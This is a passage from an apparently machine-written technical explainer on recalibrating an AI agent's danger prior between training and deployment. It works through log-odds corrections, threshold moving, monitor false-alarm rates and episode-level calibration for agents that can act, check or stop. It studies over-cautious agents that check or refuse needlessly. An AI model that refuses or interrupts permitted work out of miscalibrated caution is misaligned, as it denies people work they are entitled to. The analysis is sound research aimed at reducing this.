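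On the log-odds scale, the agent's belief after any number of calls is the prior plus the evidence from each result. Replacing the training base rate with the real one changes only the prior, which the log-odds formula lowers by 6.9. The developer can subtract 6.9 from the prior before the first call or from the total before the last one, and the final belief is the same. Either way, the agent's belief must be an explicit probability that the developer can read and change.

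It also requires that danger be fixed at the start, so that all the evidence bears on whether the episode is dangerous. Two episodes with the same belief then have the same prospects, whatever prior and evidence led to it. The best action at a 1% belief in danger is therefore the same in training and in use.

The agent also needs to have learned how to act when its belief in danger is low. In this example it started every training episode at 50%, and nineteen results without a warning lowered its belief only to 46%. A program that calculates the three costs can choose an action at 1% or 0.1% without practice. But a neural network that learned by trial and error has never had to act on a belief that low, so correcting its belief could lead to almost any behaviour. The developer could prevent this by including training episodes with strong evidence of safety. For example, a message from a verified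 sender with a likelihood ratio of 1/1,000 would lower the belief from 50% to 0.1%.

### Applying the correction at every call

Suppose the developer's software subtracts 6.9 from the log-odds of danger whenever the agent produces an estimate, and the agent uses the result as its starting point for the next call. Each warning adds 2.3. If the first three results all contain warnings, the agent's estimate of the probability of danger falls to about one in a million when it should be 50%. Sending the file at that point has an expected loss of 500, compared with 3.5 for a check.

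This agent never checks or stops, so all 1,000 dangerous episodes in a million end in a leak. Yet its average cost is 1.00, slightly lower than the uncorrected agent's. A developer who tested it only on ordinary episodes would conclude that the correction had worked. A test on dangerous episodes with several warnings would reveal the error immediately.

A similar problem affects models that generate sequences. In *ADAPCLA*, Cui, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write synthetic patient records one hospital visit at a time. To imitate a population with different rates of illness, they add the change in each diagnosis's log-odds at every predicted visit. They prove that this is correct for one diagnosis at one visit under label shift, but note that it doesn't guarantee that whole generated records will match the new population.

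Suppose 10% of a new patient population has a chronic illness at the first visit, compared with 1% of the original population, but healthy patients in both develop it at a rate of 0.1% per visit. The correction multiplies the odds of illness by 11, which is right for the first visit but makes healthy patients develop the illness about eleven times too often at later visits. By the twentieth visit, about 27% of the generated patients have it, instead of the correct 12%. The label-shift condition fails here because a patient's earlier visits already show whether the illness is present.

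Cui and colleagues tested their correction on whole records. They trained a generator on one public collection, adjusted it to the diagnosis rates of another, and used its output to train a diagnosis classifier. On real records the classifier reached an F1 score of 0.865, compared with 0.836 for the next best generator. They did not report results for the same generator without the adjustment, so the comparison doesn't show how much the adjustment contributed.

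### Confusing rates per call and per episode

With one harmful call in each dangerous episode, danger occurs in 1 of 1,000 episodes but only 1 of 20,000 calls. If the developer enters the rate per call as the agent's starting belief, one warning raises that belief to 0.05%. The agent then sends the file even though the real chance of danger is 1%. The opposite mistake, which can also happen when the prompt states a rate, makes the agent check every time.

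Using rates per call for both training and deployment doesn't solve the problem. In training, 1 call in 40 was harmful, so the correction would divide the odds by 513 instead of 999. The agent would start with an estimate of 0.19%, nearly twice the right value, and would again check in every episode. When a danger is fixed at the start of an episode, both rates have to be per episode.

### Lowering only the score for stopping

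Many agents have no explicit belief about danger, but they do score each possible next action, so a developer might lower the score for stopping, as with a refusal token. This doesn't change how the agent chooses between acting and checking. If it has seen no warning, it still checks, as if the chance of danger were 50%.

If the developer lowers the score far enough, the agent never stops without checking first, so it checks in every episode. The table compares this agent with the others over a million real episodes.

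| Agent | Leaks | Episodes with a check | Stops without a check | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0 | 981,000 | 19,000 | 1.080 |
| Correction applied once | 826 | 19,000 | 0 | 0.846 |
| Correction applied at every call | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |
| Only the score for stopping lowered | 0 | 1,000,000 | 0 | 1.005 |

Lowering the score for stopping is better than no correction, and it causes no leaks. But the person on the other end of the phone has to answer a question in every episode instead of one in 53. A developer who counts only refusals would miss this, because the agent now checks needlessly instead of stopping needlessly.

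### Dangers that arise during the task

Now suppose an attacker can plant an instruction at any time, and the chance of danger by the end of the episode is the same as before. The chance per call is then 3.4% in training and 0.005% in use. If the agent checks at the tenth call and finds no danger, its belief in danger is zero, and no correction to the log-odds can change that.

However, the agent has learned from its training episodes that ten more calls bring a 29% chance of danger, when the real chance is 0.05%. It expects to need another check before sending the file, so it estimates the loss from continuing at about 2.5. The true loss is about 0.5, because it could send the file without another check. If the agent can hand the job to a colleague for a loss of 2, it will, even though its belief about the present is exactly right.

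The danger rate therefore affects both the agent's belief about the present and its estimate of what continuing is worth. Subtracting a constant from the belief corrects only the belief. SAMPLR, the method from the ice experiment, corrects both because the agent learns from outcomes redrawn at their real rate. A final training stage on complete, realistic episodes can also correct both.

### An upper limit on the loss from a wrong prior

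Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, prove a general limit on how much a wrong prior can cost. Their main example is Thompson sampling. At each step, this method draws one possible state of the world at random from the agent's posterior and takes the action that would be best in that state. With a belief of 1%, the mail agent would act as if danger were certain in 1% of cases. Compared with the same method using the right prior, it loses at most

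2 × steps² × distance between the priors × reward range

The distance is the largest difference between any event's probabilities under the two priors. When an episode is either dangerous or safe, this is the difference between the two base rates. The reward range is the gap between the highest and lowest average reward an action can bring in a single step.

The proof shows why the number of steps enters twice. Two agents with different priors form different beliefs from the same history, so at any one step they choose differently with an average probability of at most twice the distance. More steps give them more chances to choose differently, and once they have, the agent with the wrong prior can lose the whole reward range at every step.

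For the uncorrected mail agent, the distance is 0.5 − 0.001, or 0.499, so the limit over twenty steps is 2 × 400 × 0.499, or about 399 times the reward range. This limit is useless, because no agent can lose more than twenty times the reward range in twenty steps. If the developer corrects the prior to 1 in 500, which is still twice the real rate, the distance falls to 0.001 and the limit to 0.8 times the reward range. If each step earns between 0 and 1 point, even this rough correction guarantees that the agent loses at most 0.8 points out of 20.

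The limit becomes uninformative again when the possible harm is catastrophic. The mail agent's reward range is about 1,000, so the limit after the rough correction is 800, although an agent that always stopped would lose only 5. To bring the limit below 5, the developer would have to know the base rate to within about 6 in a million, which would take about 26 million real episodes to estimate.

The limit is so loose partly because it doesn't depend on the direction of the error. A prior that is too high leads to needless checks and stops, which lose at most 5, whereas one that is too low can lead to a loss of 1,000. The formula uses 1,000 in both cases. For comparison, the agent in the table lost 0.23 per episode by using the training base rate.

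The same limit, multiplied by a number n, holds for any method whose choice of action changes at most n times as much as its belief. No n is large enough for the rule in the worked example, because the agent switches from always acting to always checking when its belief moves from just below 0.1% to just above. An agent that samples its next action from gradually changing probabilities could meet the condition.

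The squared number of steps is unavoidable in the worst case. Simchowitz and colleagues construct an example with many options, one of which gives a high reward, plus an extra option that is very rarely the best but always reveals which of the others is. An agent that assigns a small probability to the extra option being best sometimes tries it and then earns a high reward at every later step, while an agent whose prior rules this out never tries it and keeps guessing. They call the example contrived, but a developer who set the danger rate to zero would produce a similar agent that never checks for danger.

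The group also extends its result to tasks where actions change the situation, as an agent's do, but warns that the prior may be much harder to estimate in such tasks. In a simulation with six options and ten steps per episode, methods that estimated the prior from early episodes soon outperformed one that used a fixed, wrong prior.

### False alarms in long episodes

Correcting the prior doesn't by itself keep interruptions rare in long tasks. Suppose a separate monitor judges each call on its own and wrongly blocks 0.4% of the safe ones. If these errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n calls is

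1 − 0.996ⁿ

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a false alarm rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls by a deployed coding agent. At that rate, if false alarms are independent, the chance of at least one is 8% over twenty calls and 55% over 200. In that deployment, a false alarm leads to one retry and does not end the session. To keep false alarms to 1% of 200-call episodes, the rate per call would have to be about 1 in 20,000.

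An agent that carries its belief from one call to the next is less prone to this. In a safe episode, the chance that the accumulated evidence ever favours danger by a factor of k is at most 1/k, however long the episode lasts. The running test of a proposed base rate, described for image classifiers, relies on the same fact. To go from a base rate of 1 in 1,000 to an 80% belief in danger, the agent needs evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 3,996, so its chance of stopping without checking in a safe episode is at most 1 in 3,996. An agent that starts at 50% needs a ratio of only 4, so its chance could be as high as 1 in 4.

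This guarantee depends on the agent using the right likelihood ratios. If it treats a harmless cue as a warning, or counts the same email twice, its estimate of the danger can keep rising in a safe episode.

### Calibrating over whole episodes

Developers can also control errors per episode without reliable probabilities. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) does this for robots that follow spoken or written instructions. A language model proposes several next steps and scores each one. If exactly one scores above a threshold, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

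A threshold that is right for 95% of single steps would be right for far fewer whole tasks. Standard methods for setting it also assume independent cases, while the steps of a task depend on one another and on what the robot has already done. Ren and colleagues therefore calibrate on complete tasks:

1. Collect a set of tasks like those the robot will face, and have people label the correct option at every step.
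2. For each task, find the lowest score that the model gave to a correct option at any step.
3. Choose the threshold so that this lowest score is above it in the desired share of tasks, with a small allowance for the size of the set.
4. Use the same threshold at every step of a new task.

If the lowest score is above the threshold, all the others are too, so the correct option is among those the robot considers at every step. The method works even if the model's scores are badly calibrated, because poor scores only make the robot ask for help more often. But it assumes that the person always gives the right answer.

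In one experiment, a robot arm sorted three toy foods according to a simulated person's tastes, which the robot knew only in part. The target was success in 75% of tasks, and the robot succeeded in 74% of 50 trials. It asked for help at 58% of steps, compared with 72% for a simpler method tuned to plan equally well. But it still asked at least once in 92% of trials, compared with 100% for the simpler method. If requests were independent across the three steps of a task, a robot that asked at 58% of steps would ask at least once in 93% of trials, so a modest improvement per step can almost disappear over a whole task.

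For danger alarms, the developer would reverse the method and record the highest danger score in each safe episode. With 400 safe episodes, setting the threshold at the fourth-highest of these scores would raise a false alarm in at most about 1% of new safe episodes, regardless of how the calls within an episode depend on one another. Setting the threshold this way requires no dangerous episodes, but as with a refusal threshold, the developer still has to check how often it misses danger and how much harm its errors cause.

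### Why logs from an over-cautious agent mislead

The log of an over-cautious agent already in use is unsuitable for calibration. Ren and colleagues require calibration tasks from the same distribution as later use, with the correct action carried out at every earlier step. The log meets neither requirement, because the agent stopped where it should have continued.

Suppose the uncorrected agent stops as soon as it sees a warning. Its log then contains no episode with two warnings, although the corrected agent will encounter some. A threshold chosen from these shortened episodes would produce more alarms than expected once the agent starts finishing its work.

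The log also doesn't show whether the episodes in which the agent stopped, 19,000 out of a million, were dangerous. If the developer counts every stop as a danger averted, the estimated base rate is 2%, twenty times too high, which would appear to justify the agent's caution. If the developer leaves these episodes out, the estimate is 0.08%, close to the real 0.1%. But this removes every episode with a warning, so the developer can't estimate how often a warning means real danger.

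The developer can fill the gap by having people check a random sample of the stops. They would find about nine dangerous episodes for every 1,000 they checked. To see what happens later in a task, the developer also has to let some stopped episodes continue, either in a copy of the system where a leak does no harm or with a person approving each call. The developer may have to repeat this after the correction.

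### How the four methods fare

Adjusting the outputs is the best method when the agent has an explicit belief about a danger whose presence or absence is fixed at the start. Most language-model agents have no such belief, but ordinary software can keep one for them, starting from the real base rate and adding a detector's evidence from each call. The correction is then made once, in the base rate, where anyone can inspect it. Errors in the detector's likelihood ratios are the main weakness, because they also add up over the episode.

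Moving the thresholds can produce exactly the same decisions as correcting the agent's estimates, provided that the developer moves every threshold. On the uncorrected agent's scale, the boundary between acting and checking moves from 0.1% to 50.1%, and the one between checking and stopping moves from 80% to 99.97%. If the agent's scores are not probabilities, the developer can set a threshold on whole episodes, as described above. This flexibility makes moving thresholds the most practical method for a monitor that can only raise an alarm or stay silent, but it can't correct an agent's expectations about later danger.

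Of the four methods, only a final training stage can both correct those expectations and work without an explicit belief. Its main drawbacks are still that it requires newly collected episodes and may cause forgetting, a risk that Plaut's experiments on risky tasks do not resolve.

Cui and colleagues found a reason to be cautious about combining this stage with a fixed constant. When they trained their record generator with a constant added to its scores and then removed the constant all at once, the generator failed on rare diagnoses. Reducing the constant gradually to zero during training gave the best results on most of their measures. They studied health records and trained each version only once, but a developer who wants to move a correction from the software into the model's weights could also try reducing it gradually.

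Stating the base rate in the prompt is the easiest method to apply but the least reliable. The statement stays in context, so the agent rereads it at every call. If the agent has noted a 1% chance of danger and then combines this with the stated 1 in 1,000, it makes the same error as applying the correction at every call. Asking the agent to list all the evidence since the start and estimate the danger afresh might prevent this, but the developer would have to test it.

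The instructions around a model can change its caution. Yang and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 in OpenClaw, agent software that pushes the model to keep using its tools until the task is done. The model completed 36.6% of the authorised tasks that looked risky, up from 28.7%, and blocked unauthorised actions as reliably as before. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, different software reduced completed tasks from 55.9% to 45.6% and raised blocked actions from 83.6% to 94.3%, much as a change of threshold would. Neither test involved a stated base rate.

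Yang and colleagues also come closest to testing a correction applied to agents after training. They trained a small model to revise the agent's reasoning before each action, based on the episode so far. Across ten combinations of model and software, it raised the completion of authorised tasks by an average of 18.2 percentage points, with gains in all ten. It raised the blocking of unauthorised actions by an average of 5.4 points, with no decline in eight of the ten. A new prior or threshold would normally improve one of these figures and worsen the other, so the improvement in both suggests that the small model helps agents read the evidence, which is a different problem from a wrong base rate.

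These agents were existing models whose share of dangerous training episodes is unknown. The ice experiment controlled the training conditions, but it corrected the agents while they were learning. Plaut trained agents in two stages without measuring their danger prior, and the robots that ask for help had no excess of danger to correct. None of these experiments took an agent trained on a known danger-enriched mix, applied one of the four methods and measured its decisions at the real base rate. The support for using each method on agents therefore comes from calculation and from results in simpler systems.
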